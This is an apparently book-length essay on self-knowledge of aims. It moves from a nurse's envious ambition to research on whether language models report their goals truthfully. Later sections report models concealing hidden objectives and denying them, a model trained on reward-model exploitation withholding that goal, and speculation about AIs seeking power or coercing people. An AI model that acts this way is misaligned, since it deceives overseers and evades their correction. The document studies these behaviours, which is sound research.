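Hubin's main objection is that a desire can fail the test for reasons unrelated to its merits. A man who wants tripe for dinner might lose his appetite if he vividly pictured where tripe comes from, but that doesn't make it irrational for him to eat it while he still wants it. Through some quirk of brain chemistry, vivid awareness of the facts might even destroy a person's ability to desire anything. Hubin concludes that what matters is whether a desire *should* survive the facts, not whether it would.

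Surviving the test is just as hard to interpret. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* distinguishes two readings. If a desire counts as rational whenever it survives, for whatever reason, the nurse's desire could pass just because her envy is stubborn. If a desire survives only because the person recognises that it is rational, she needs a way of recognising this other than the test. The chapter also argues that Brandt has really described how to tell psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones.

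Brandt's own defence was that people prefer to have rational desires and that irrational ones tend to harm them. He admitted that this gives no reason to someone who cares about neither happiness nor inner conflict. His procedure is still a sensible way for the nurse to find out what she would be taking on, even if she can't use it to determine whether her want is rational.

### Elster's sour grapes

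Elster's *Sour Grapes* takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes, decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation. A drive brings the fox's desires into line with what he can get, and it works "behind his back". Elster thinks this is a problem for the utilitarian theory that it is right to satisfy people's desires, because if people could adapt to anything, whatever we did would satisfy them.

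The nurse's earlier contempt for management might have been sour grapes, even though she seems to be the fox's opposite because she began to want something when her sister got it. Suppose she had called the job paperwork because she had assumed for years that nobody with her background would get to run a ward. Her sister's promotion would then have made her envious and also shown her that the job was within reach. Elster's account would then cast doubt on her old indifference rather than on her new want.

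Colburn objects that Elster never clearly separates sour grapes from character planning, Elster's term for knowingly adjusting one's wants to one's circumstances. Elster wouldn't object to a nurse who sees that no ward is available and deliberately learns to take more pleasure in bedside work. But he can't distinguish sour grapes from this just by saying that they are unconscious, because people don't usually plan to become hungry or sleepy either.

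Colburn's solution is to look for "covert" influences, which explain a preference only as long as the person is unaware of them. The fox could not think "I call the grapes sour because I can't reach them" and still sincerely believe, for that reason, that they were sour. Colburn holds that people do not decide for themselves what is valuable when their commitments have covert explanations. The nurse's envy was hidden from her, but it need not have been covert in this sense, because people can know they are envious and still find what they envy attractive.

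### Christman's condition for autonomy

John Christman's test concerns autonomy, roughly a person's government of her own life. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's 1991 version. In that version, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she done so. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

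If the nurse had noticed in the spring that envy was influencing her, she might well have resisted it, telling herself that she wasn't going to spend her life keeping up with her sister. If she would have resisted, then on this version of the test she is not autonomous in wanting the post, even if she is now glad that she wants it.

Christman raised this difficulty himself in *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993). He noted that he might love being able to play the piano but hate his crotchety old teacher's methods. He also conceded that what a person would have done can depend on irrelevant accidents. The nurse, for example, might have resisted her envy on the day of the lunch but laughed at it a week later.

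Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, therefore asks how a person would feel about the desire itself in light of its history. He imagines a revolutionary who remains devoted to the cause only because she has suppressed the memory of being kidnapped and tortured. If she would disavow her devotion on learning this, her autonomy is in question. She would have to feel deeply alienated from it, which for Christman means feeling that it constrains her like an outside force and wanting to reject it and resist its effects.

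This version gives more plausible results for the nurse. She is autonomous if she would endorse her want after learning about the envy, but not if the want would then feel alien to her. The test is also hypothetical, so she can pass it without ever discovering the envy. Christman needs this because he accepts the evidence that people often misidentify the causes of their behaviour.

Quante (2012) objects in *Autonomous by default* that Christman now asks for too little, because on Christman's view only deep alienation counts against autonomy. Many people are somewhere between wholehearted endorsement and deep alienation. The nurse might be uneasy about her want for months without rejecting it, and Christman would have to count her as autonomous throughout. That seems right if she is only embarrassed, but less so if she goes to the interview mainly because she can't bring herself to cancel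 it.

### Debunking a value by its origin

The nurse may be less concerned about her autonomy than about whether the post is worth having. A debunking argument aims to undermine a value by showing that its cause has nothing to do with its worth. In her case it would go like this:

1. Envy would have made the post look worthwhile to her whether or not it was.
2. So the fact that it looks worthwhile to her is no evidence that it is.
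3. If she has no other evidence, she should stop believing that it is worthwhile.

Suppose that before the promotion she would have given herself a one in three chance of finding the work worthwhile. If envy was 90% likely to make the post attractive to her whether or not she would find the work worthwhile, its attractiveness is not evidence either way, and the chance is still one in three. Now suppose she stands in for a manager for a month and enjoys it. If that was 80% likely if she would find the work worthwhile and 20% likely if she wouldn't, the chance rises to two in three. Her want still began in envy, but she now has a separate reason to think the post would be worthwhile.

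Learning that a motive had a bad origin can take away a reason a person thought she had for her aim, so that she has to look for another. It doesn't make the aim worthless, and philosophers call the mistake of thinking it does the genetic fallacy.

The argument applies most clearly to beliefs. Hume held that desires don't represent anything and so can't be true or false, although they can rest on irrational beliefs. In Hubin's example, a man wants to wear a garlic necklace because he believes in vampires. The nurse wants a say over staffing because she believes it would make her patients safer. If envy led her to believe this, she should check whether it's true.

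Hubin defends a view close to Hume's about basic desires, meaning desires that don't depend on a further desire. He thinks we can examine their causes, content and consequences, but that there are no reasons for them. If the nurse simply likes being in charge, on this view learning why she likes it can't show that she has made a mistake. Derek Parfit disagreed, holding that it is irrational to desire something that is in no respect worth desiring. If he was right, a debunking argument could also threaten basic desires.

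The nurse can answer the argument because she doubts only one of her values and can still judge the post by how well it would serve her patients. A debunker who traced all her values to causes unrelated to their worth would leave her with nothing to judge it by. But he would then have to explain why his argument doesn't apply equally to the values that guide his own reasoning, such as caring about evidence.

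### The duty to know one's motives

Immanuel Kant thought people have a duty to examine their motives and find out whether the source of their actions is pure or impure. Ware (2009), in *The Duty of Self-Knowledge*, quotes what Kant called the first command of all duties to oneself, which includes "know your heart—whether it is good or evil". Learning that envy drew the nurse to the post would not settle whether her motive is pure, since she might now be applying for her patients' sake.

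Yet Kant also held that experience can never establish with complete certainty that someone acted purely from duty, because a hidden impulse of self-love may have been at work. Ware distinguishes two obstacles. People can't directly observe the basis of their own character, and they are prone to flatter themselves. Kant suggested that they could infer their character from their conduct, but Ware points out that they would judge it with the same bias.

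Modern psychology has deepened the doubt about whether people can know their motives. The psychologist Nick Chater, whom Hubacher Haerle discusses, thinks true motives can't be uncovered because there is nothing to find. If he is right, people have no duty to know their motives, since they can have a duty only to do what they are able to do. Hubacher Haerle replies that a task can be difficult without often ending in failure. Climbers may usually reach the top by a hard mountain route, even though it takes great effort and care. This shows that people could fulfil the duty, but not that those who examine themselves carefully usually identify their motives correctly.

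Other philosophers try to save the duty by reinterpreting Kant. *Kant on Moral Self-Opacity* argues that Kant need not be read as denying that we can know the grounds of our actions, since for Kant someone who acts from duty is conscious of the moral law determining her will. Ware bases his solution on Kant's theory of conscience, which concerns whether a person has examined herself sincerely. MacKenzie (2025) argues that even unsuccessful self-scrutiny has moral value, because it affirms a person's moral worth and commitment to moral responsibility.

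A duty to try is easier to defend than a duty to succeed. The nurse could fulfil the duty to try by asking whether she would want the post as much if her sister had never been promoted, and by taking her friend's answer seriously if it was less flattering than her own.

### When the cause matters to the plan

The nurse could have pursued the post rationally without ever learning about her envy. She needs to know the cause of a want only when the answer could properly change what she does, which can happen in several ways:

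- **Her aim rests on a belief she hasn't checked.** If she has never looked into whether managers' control of staffing makes patients safer, she needs to know whether she believes it on evidence or because she wanted the post.
- **The want has to last.** She would be selling her flat and moving to another city, and envy may pass within a year. It would matter much less if she only wanted to go to a concert.
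- **A second aim may be affecting her choices.** If she keeps preferring posts with grand titles to posts with more control of staffing, she should ask what the titles are for.
- **Other people depend on her motives.** If a hospital asked her to assess candidates for a job and her sister was one of them, she would need to know about the envy in order to step aside.

Otherwise, knowing the cause is optional. If the nurse has tried the work, checked her beliefs about it and wanted the post steadily for two years, she can make up her mind about the post on its merits, as Moran describes, without asking how she first came to want it.

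Looking for causes also has drawbacks. Christman imagines a woman who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering the value of her relationship. Her partner may be shaken even if she has decided she is more committed than ever. Similarly, a person who keeps re-examining her own aims can weaken her commitment to them.

The nurse can't always tell in advance whether a hidden cause would matter, but there are warning signs. She began to want the post within a week, after years of indifference, and she is about to move to another city for it. She would be wise to find out what happened in the spring before she sells her flat.

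## What stated aims reveal about operative ones

At the interview, a member of the panel asks the nurse what she is after. She answers that she wants a say over staffing so that her patients will be safer. The panel has to decide how far to trust this. Her answer reveals the aim that guides her only if four conditions hold:

1. She knows the aim. If a wish to outrank her sister were guiding her without her noticing, even an honest answer would leave it out.
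2. She reports it sincerely. She might know that she mainly wants the title and say something else.
3. She understands the question as the panel means it. She might name the next step in her plan when the panel wants to know what the plan is for.
4. She will keep the aim in new circumstances. The panel wants to know what will guide her next winter, when two nurses are off sick and the budget has run out.

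Without the fourth condition, her answer could be true on the day she gives it, but the panel could not use it to predict what she will do in the job.

### How much one answer is worth

Suppose the panel thinks, before the nurse speaks, that nine in ten applicants like her mainly want to run a ward well. Of those who do, 95% say so, and the rest are too nervous or modest to. How much the panel learns from her answer then depends on how often applicants with other aims say the same thing.

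Applicants know what interview panels like to hear, so perhaps 90% of those with another aim also claim X. Out of 1,000 applicants, 900 have aim X and 855 of them claim it, while 90 of the other 100 also claim it. The probability that an applicant who claims X has it is therefore 855/945, or about 0.905, which is barely higher than the 0.9 the panel assumed before asking.

If only 20% of the applicants with another aim would claim X, there are just 20 false claims to set against the 855 true ones. The probability rises to 855/875, or about 0.977. The panel also learns much more from an applicant who doesn't claim X:

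| Share of applicants with another aim who claim X | Probability of X if she claims it | Probability of X if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.905 | 0.818 |
| 20% | 0.977 | 0.36 |

The panel starts with odds of 9 to 1 and multiplies them by the ratio of the two rates, which is 95/90 in the first case and 95/20 in the second. A confident or detailed answer is better evidence only if applicants with other aims would find it harder to give.

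Some false claims may be sincere. An applicant who doesn't realise that she is pursuing status may look for a respectable aim and name X. Ignorance and insincerity both raise the rate of false claims, and the panel can't tell them apart from the answer alone. It can learn more from a question that requires some applicants to give up something they want. If it offers a deputy's post with full control of staffing but a lower title, an applicant who wants the title has to give it up to stay consistent with her stated aim.

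### Motives in questionnaires and in stories

The psychologist David McClelland distinguished the motives people attribute to themselves on questionnaires from what he called implicit motives, which he measured indirectly. People taking his test look at an ambiguous picture, such as one of two women working in a laboratory, and write a short story about it. Trained readers then count how often the characters strive to do something well, enjoy each other's company or influence other people.

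The two measures hardly agree. William Spangler pooled earlier studies of the achievement motive in 1992 and found an average correlation of about 0.09, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Martin Köllner and Oliver Schultheiss did the same in 2014 for achievement, affiliation and power together, and found about 0.13. At a correlation of 0.13, if we pick two people at random, the one who describes herself as more ambitious will write the more ambitious stories only about 54% of the time.

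Part of the disagreement is noise, because the same person may write quite different stories on different days. But noise probably doesn't explain most of it. If we assume reliabilities of 0.6 for the stories and 0.8 for the questionnaire, correcting for noise raises the correlation from 0.13 to only about 0.19.

McClelland thought that implicit motives predict what people drift towards over the years when nobody is prompting them, and that self-attributed motives, which the questionnaires measure, predict what they choose when a situation calls for a deliberate decision. A motive in his sense is much more general than an aim. The nurse could write stories with no trace of a wish for power and still be after the ward manager's post, as her references and train times show. The weak correlation is therefore poor evidence that people don't know what they are planning towards. It is more worrying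 for the fourth condition, because a nurse who sincerely sets out to be a manager but takes little pleasure in having influence over people might get the post and lose interest in it.

### Candour in language models

Researchers can't easily give a person an aim and then check whether she reports it, but they can do this with a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. People disagree about whether such a program wants anything. These experiments require only that something steers its choices and that researchers can compare this with what it reports.

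Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 an ordinary task along with a second objective that it was told to keep secret. In one task, the model had to arrange travel for visitors to a conference but book only American Airlines flights, although they cost far more. In another, it had to get a user's email address while tutoring them. When the researchers afterwards asked it to choose between a statement that it had hidden goals and a statement that it didn't, it always chose the second.

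They then trained the model to admit factual errors. They wrote 385 school-level questions and paired each with a correct answer in one example and a false answer in another. In each example, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. None of the 770 examples mentions a hidden objective, yet after this training the model nearly always admitted its hidden objectives. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives it admitted with the share of its admissions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98.

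Since the retrained model almost never confessed to an objective it didn't have, that score means it admitted to roughly 96 or 97 of every 100 hidden objectives it did have. Suppose there is a 0.9 probability that a model has no hidden objective. A denial from the original GPT-4.1 leaves that probability at 0.9, because the original model would deny having one either way. A denial from the retrained model raises the probability above 0.99.

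However, the hidden objective was always in the system prompt, the written instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, so the model could read it. The experiment therefore tests sincerity and provides very little evidence about self-knowledge.

One variation that Li and colleagues tried fits this reading well. They picked hard questions that the model consistently got wrong, so that its beliefs differed from the truth. Most of the improvement disappeared when they trained it to call these answers false, which they were, but much of it came back when they trained it to call them true, as it believed. So the model needed training in matching its reports to its beliefs, and whether those beliefs were correct mattered less.

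The retrained model carried out its hidden objectives about as often as before. It described what its instructions told it to do whether or not it had done so, and on some tasks it achieved the hidden objective less than half the time. It may have been pursuing the objective even when it failed, but it might have given the same report if it had ignored the instruction, in which case it would have been reporting an assigned aim rather than an operative one.

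Li and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to objectives a model acquires in training, because it might learn to pursue one without being able to describe it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues studied an objective acquired this way. They trained a version of Anthropic's model Claude to exploit the biases of reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), this version tended not to reveal the goal when asked about it directly, but researchers found patterns in its internal activity that corresponded to the goal.

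Such reluctance could come from ignorance or a lack of candour. Li and colleagues mention that Marks's team recovered partial hints of the objective by writing the first words of the model's answer for it. This suggests that the model could describe part of its objective and had been withholding it, though a model that has to finish the sentence "My secret objective is" may make something up. Marks and colleagues had also trained the model on documents about the biases, so it had read about its objective as well as practised it.

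### Tendencies learned from examples

To test self-knowledge, researchers need to give a model a tendency without describing it. Jan Betley and colleagues did this in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025) through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. In one case, the examples showed a gamble being chosen over a smaller but certain reward. When asked about its attitude to risk, the model described itself as risk-seeking, although no example contained such a description.

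Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reran three of these experiments on other models. The models trained to take risks described themselves accurately every time. Those trained to write insecure code described themselves accurately in 82% to 85% of their answers, depending on the training method. Some questions offered only two possible answers, so guessing would have got a fair number right.

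The third experiment comes closest to testing an aim. The model plays a game in which it tries to get a person to say a particular word, such as "ring", without saying the word itself or revealing that there is a game. Researchers later ask the model for the target word, or for a film title that contains it. The models answered correctly in 66% to 72% of cases for "ring" and 56% to 68% for "spring". They had to steer a conversation towards an outcome, which is something like planning, and they could usually name that outcome.

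A model that accurately describes its own tendencies has not necessarily looked inward to find them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability* that the training that made a model take risks may simply have made it call itself risk-seeking too. Bozoukov and colleagues found some support for this. They could reproduce nearly all of the accurate self-description by adding one fixed pattern to a model's internal activity, and the patterns for risk and for insecure code had almost nothing in common. Some overlap would be more likely if the model used a single faculty to inspect its tendencies.

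If risk-taking models call themselves risk-seeking and cautious ones don't, these reports are good evidence of the models' tendencies, whatever produced them. The mechanism still matters to someone deciding whether to believe such a report, because if training creates the tendency and the description separately, some other kind of training might create one without the other.

Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, found a case of this in a small study that trained a model to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar, again without stating the rule. The share of answers free of all five ingredients rose from 4% to about 90%. Agarwal also asked the model, before and after training, to list the ingredients it would use and any that a traditional chef would use but it would avoid. Before training, it named an average of 0.48 of the five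 ingredients as ones it would avoid. After training, the average fell to 0.16 when the model had learned by imitating examples and to 0.07 when it had learned from rewards.

The training seems to have suppressed talk of these ingredients in general, because the models also became much worse at saying what an ordinary chef would put in a dish. But they could still partly predict their own behavior. When Agarwal asked which ingredients the model would personally use, its answers correctly predicted whether each banned ingredient would appear in its recipes 88% of the time, compared with 77% for a guess based on how often it left each one out. The model could not list the banned ingredients, so anyone who had asked only for that list would have concluded that it had no knowledge of its own habits.

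Wording also mattered in the study by Li and colleagues. Questions about harm were worse at exposing hidden objectives than questions about hidden goals. One reason is that a model told to book overpriced flights can truthfully deny doing anything harmful. Asking about the same aim in several ways helps to satisfy the third condition.

### Reporting what weighs in a choice

Plunkett and colleagues asked models to describe themselves in more detail than a word like "risk-seeking". They fine-tuned two OpenAI models on 5,000 choices made for 100 characters, each of whom faced a different kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats that differed in ceiling height, floor area and three other respects. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one per attribute, and used them to work out which option the character would prefer. The models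 were trained only on the choices, and they could not infer the weights from what people usually like, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

The researchers then gave the models new choices and estimated the weights guiding them. In separate conversations, where the models could not see those choices, the researchers asked how heavily each feature counted. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for one model and 0.50 for the other. Before fine-tuning, the same models' answers had almost no correlation with these weights. When the researchers trained the models to give accurate reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to about 0.75.

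This is the strongest evidence so far that a model can describe in some detail what guides its choices. One limit is that the preferences belonged to Macbeth and the other characters, and the nurse might likewise know exactly what a colleague wants from a medical school without wanting it herself. Plunkett and colleagues partly address this worry by showing that training in accurate reporting also improved the models' reports about weights they had before any fine-tuning.

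The reports also cover only the weights, not their origin. A model could correctly report that ceiling height counts heavily in Macbeth's choices without being able to report that 50 training examples gave it that weight.

In a later study, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, followed an open model called Qwen3 through this kind of training. They measured how well its choices matched the intended preferences, and how well its reports matched the preferences that its choices revealed:

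| Stage of training | Choices against intended preferences | Reports against revealed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At step 1,000, the model's choices already fit its preferences well, but it could barely report those preferences. By step 3,000 it could report them, although nobody had trained it to. Smaller versions of Qwen3 learned to choose about equally well, but their reports never became accurate. Two of them tended to report the opposite of what their choices revealed.

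Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a difference inside the model. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and in the later, more accurate version the preferences were five or six layers earlier than before. They guess that a preference has to be stored early enough for the parts of the network that put things into words to use it. To test this, they repeated the training on a medium-sized Qwen3 model that had failed to report its preferences, this time letting only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers change, and its reports improved markedly.

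They then compared 32 models that reported accurately with 32 that did not. Choosing and reporting shared more components in the accurate models, with an average similarity of 0.34, against 0.08 in the others. A report can be accurate by luck, but if the same stored preference produces both the choice and the report, the report should change when the preference does.

The model at step 1,000 is the clearest example of a preference that guides a model's choices but that the model can't report. It doesn't show an agent deliberating towards an aim it can't state, because the task didn't require the model to work out means to an end or to fit one plan with another. The model picked one of two flats in a single step, which is closer to a habit.

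### Accounts of how an answer came about

Anthropic's researchers compared Claude's account of its own arithmetic with the computation they traced inside it. When Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, one path through the network estimates the size of the answer while another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the method taught in school, adding the columns and carrying the 1.

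Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations but had to find its own way to calculate. If so, it gave the explanation that an outsider would have given, as Nisbett and Wilson think people do. It was right about the task, which was to add two numbers, and about the answer.

This finding is about one small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a process that has no obvious everyday description. It shows that a fluent account of a computation can be false, but it gives no reason to think that models are equally wrong about what they are trying to do.

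### Detecting a planted thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) changed a model's internal activity and looked for a change in its report, rather than comparing a report with an existing process. Lindsey recorded the model's activity as it read text in capital letters, then subtracted its activity for an ordinary text to get a pattern that represented capitals. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into it, added the pattern in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately replied that it noticed an injected thought related to loudness or shouting.

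The two best models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings. Across 100 trials with no injection, Anthropic's released models never reported one. So a report is strong evidence that an injection occurred, but the lack of a report is only weak evidence that none did. If half of all trials include an injection, the lack of a report lowers its probability only from 50% to about 44%. If models notice other hidden influences no more often than this, we can expect to learn little when they don't mention one.

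Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on intention. The researchers wrote an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as though it were the model's reply, and then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. It usually called the word an accident. But if they had also added the pattern for bread to the model's activity before that reply, it tended to accept the word as intended. It seems to have checked the word against its earlier internal activity. People handed the wrong photograph in the choice-blindness experiments mostly failed to make the equivalent check. The model was still easy to fool, since it accepted the planted pattern as a sign of its own intention.

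In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that such models may only be detecting that something is odd. They added a third kind of trial, which leaves the model's internal activity unchanged but uses a prompt that says the model is obsessed with some concept. A model that could inspect its own states should be able to tell this apart from an injection. Two open models, Llama and Gemma, reproduced Lindsey's result, but they also tended to report an injection when only the prompt was odd. When the researchers let the models choose between a strange prompt, an injection and neither, Llama did little better than chance and Gemma mostly answered "neither".

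They could not run this test on Claude, because nobody outside Anthropic has access to its internal activity. They also object more generally that everything a language model does depends on its internal states, so a report can depend on those states without the model monitoring them. A model that judges whether a film review is positive uses its internal representation of the review, but nobody would call that introspection.

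This is a good objection to the claim that models have an inner sense of the kind Armstrong described. Singh and colleagues grant that self-knowledge by inference or by transparency is much easier to achieve, and either could be enough to make a stated aim informative. George, who was supposed to have no inner sense, could still say correctly that he believed it was raining. But their experiment does show how such a report could go wrong, since a model that relies on odd features of the prompt will misreport its own condition whenever the prompt is misleading.

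Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment on two very large open models with 821 concepts. Depending on where they added the pattern, the Qwen model reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent answers, but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. Its wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept, and about three quarters of the 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something unusual has happened and then guesses what it was. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view of people.

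The result calls for some caution because injection also made the model more likely to agree with strange suggestions. Under one setting, 29% of the time it reported feeling as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so its detections were probably not just a habit of saying yes. If the conclusion is right, part of an answer can be reliable while the rest is invented.

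### What any model would say

A report can be accurate without containing any information specific to the agent who gives it. If the nurse says that she would rather not work permanent nights, she is probably right, but her friend could have said the same about almost any nurse. To test whether a model's self-reports contain information specific to that model, researchers compare its predictions about itself with predictions from other sources.

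*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) trained models to predict features of how they would respond to a prompt. Each model predicted its own responses better than other models did, even when those models were trained on the same record of its behaviour. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) found that, without special training, models on average also predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. The tasks included predicting the fifth word of their answer to a question and which side of a moral dilemma they would take after thinking it through.

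The results were much worse when Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked about conduct that matters more. They used nine tests of behaviour, including lying under pressure and breaking rules while carrying out a task, and 12 entries from six laboratories, some of which were the same model with and without extra reasoning. In one test, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, separately for each academic subject. They then checked whether a model could predict in which subjects it would give way most often. Averaged over all the tests, the predictions correlated with measured behaviour as follows:

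| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about itself, after seeing its own record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Its answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the exact questions | 0.35 |

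The models' predictions were no better when they were asked about themselves than when they were asked about AI agents in general. Newer and larger models predicted somewhat better, but only because they knew more about how AI assistants behave. Self-knowledge could have helped, since nearly all of the reliable variation in the tests of rule-breaking was specific to the individual model. An outside model that read the same record of past behaviour also predicted the model better than the model predicted itself, with a correlation of 0.28 against 0.19.

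The one reliable effect of asking models about "you" rather than AI agents in general was to lower their estimates of harmful behaviour, by about 15 percentage points. Some models gave the same answer for every subject, predicting that they would never give way. If a model that often gives way and one that seldom does both deny it, their denials do little to help us tell them apart.

It is not obvious why Naphade and colleagues found an advantage where Blandfort and Pawar did not. One likely reason is that a model can predict its next few words by starting to work out the answer and reporting part of it, but this doesn't help it predict how often it will behave a certain way over hundreds of cases. Another is that training gives models a strong tendency to describe themselves as honest and helpful, which could distort predictions about their behaviour but has little bearing on what the fifth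 word of an answer will be.

Predicting what one will do is also different from knowing what one is trying to do. A woman on a diet who says she will refuse the cake may be wrong about the first but right about the second. Similarly, a model that gives up a correct answer under pressure was not necessarily trying to please the user. The findings of Blandfort and Pawar are therefore a reason to distrust models' predictions of their own behaviour, but they are weaker evidence about whether a model can report what it is trying to do during a task.

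Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the retrained model's predictions partly described how it behaved before retraining.

### Aims an agent has not yet formed

A report can fail the fourth condition even if the agent is sincere and knows its present aims perfectly. *Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?*, a post on an online AI forum, argues that this could happen with future AI systems. It calls an AI misaligned if it pursues goals fairly coherently and would behave egregiously in some situations, for example by trying to take power from people. Such an AI is "unknowingly" misaligned if people are more confident than the AI is that it will behave this way.

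The argument is that an AI will meet situations it could not foresee, and may be unable to tell how it would act in them until it is in them. It might change its values after a long stretch of philosophical reflection, or after learning how people have treated AI systems. It might not think of taking power until an obvious opportunity made it consider the idea. If somebody asked about its aims before any of this happened, it could honestly describe itself as helpful. It also could not always learn from its own past, because copies of a model working on different tasks may have no memory of what the others have done.

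The post gives a rough estimate that 4.5% of misaligned AIs in the near future would be in this position. This is the product of three guesses:

- There is a 25% chance that the AI can't discover its values by introspection. The guess is fairly low because experiments have had some early success and introspection takes few resources, though developers may choose not to train for it.
- There is a 30% chance that it can't discover them by reflecting on its past behaviour or on what it would do in imagined cases. This kind of reasoning seems to lag behind skills such as coding, and an AI may not have much time for it.
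- There is a 60% chance that people can discover its values through experiments while the AI can't do so by experimenting on itself.

The post presents these as very quick guesses, and multiplying them is valid only if each one already takes the others into account. An AI that is poor at introspection may well be poor at reflection too. If the chance of poor reflection is 60% among such AIs, the total doubles to 9%. The total also covers only cases in which people know better than the AI. Without that requirement, the first two guesses give a 7.5% chance that an AI cannot discover its values through either introspection or reflection. Blandfort and Pawar's results make the 25% look low for the models they tested, but future models may be better at introspection, especially if developers train them for it.

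The post also treats knowing one's goals as being able to predict one's future behaviour, which conflates two kinds of ignorance. Before her sister's promotion, the nurse could not have predicted that she would soon want to run a ward, but she was not ignorant of a present aim, because she did not yet want to run one. An AI that would seek power only after years of reflection may be in the same position. But an AI that had been quietly favouring its own power all along without knowing it would be wrong about a present aim. Careful observation might already reveal this second kind of AI, while only a change of circumstances reveals the first.

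An agent that suspects it will have a certain aim in the future can have a reason to act now. The post compares such an agent to a woman who thinks she may one day want children and freezes her eggs to keep the choice open. She can sincerely say that she doesn't want children, and anyone who relied only on that statement would be surprised by her appointment at the clinic. An agent that isn't sure what it will want may collect money or influence because they would be useful for many aims.

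A companion post, *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, describes how an agent might come to a new aim just by thinking. In its example, a future assistant breaks a long task into parts. After finishing one part, the assistant asks itself why it was doing it, and the answer is the next goal up. Repeating the question leads it to the user's request. It has learned that misunderstanding a higher goal wastes work, so it may go on to ask why it does what users request. This is like Anscombe's chain of questions, except that the man at the pump had a final answer and the assistant may not, because its training has given it many habits of helpfulness but no definite statement of what they are for.

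The assistant might conclude that its goal is just to follow instructions, or to be helpful in the way its developers intended. But it might instead decide that avoiding harm comes first and requires forcing people to be safe. Each conclusion makes a vague end specific, as the nurse did when she decided what would count as independence at work. Unlike the assistant, the nurse could test a proposal against her other ends and against how it struck her. The post expresses doubt that anyone can predict which proposal an assistant would settle on, even one that starts out with good values, because its reasoning may lead it to consider situations very unlike anything in its training.

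The same reasoning could make an aim more stable. An agent that sees its goals competing for time has a reason to rank them and then keep its future self from accidentally changing the ranking. Its stated aims would then be a better guide to its later conduct. The post reports no known experiments on the question as of September 2025, but suggests that existing models could be used for them. In a simple experiment, researchers could ask a model for its aims, have it reason about them at length and ask again, while checking whether its choices changed along with its answers.
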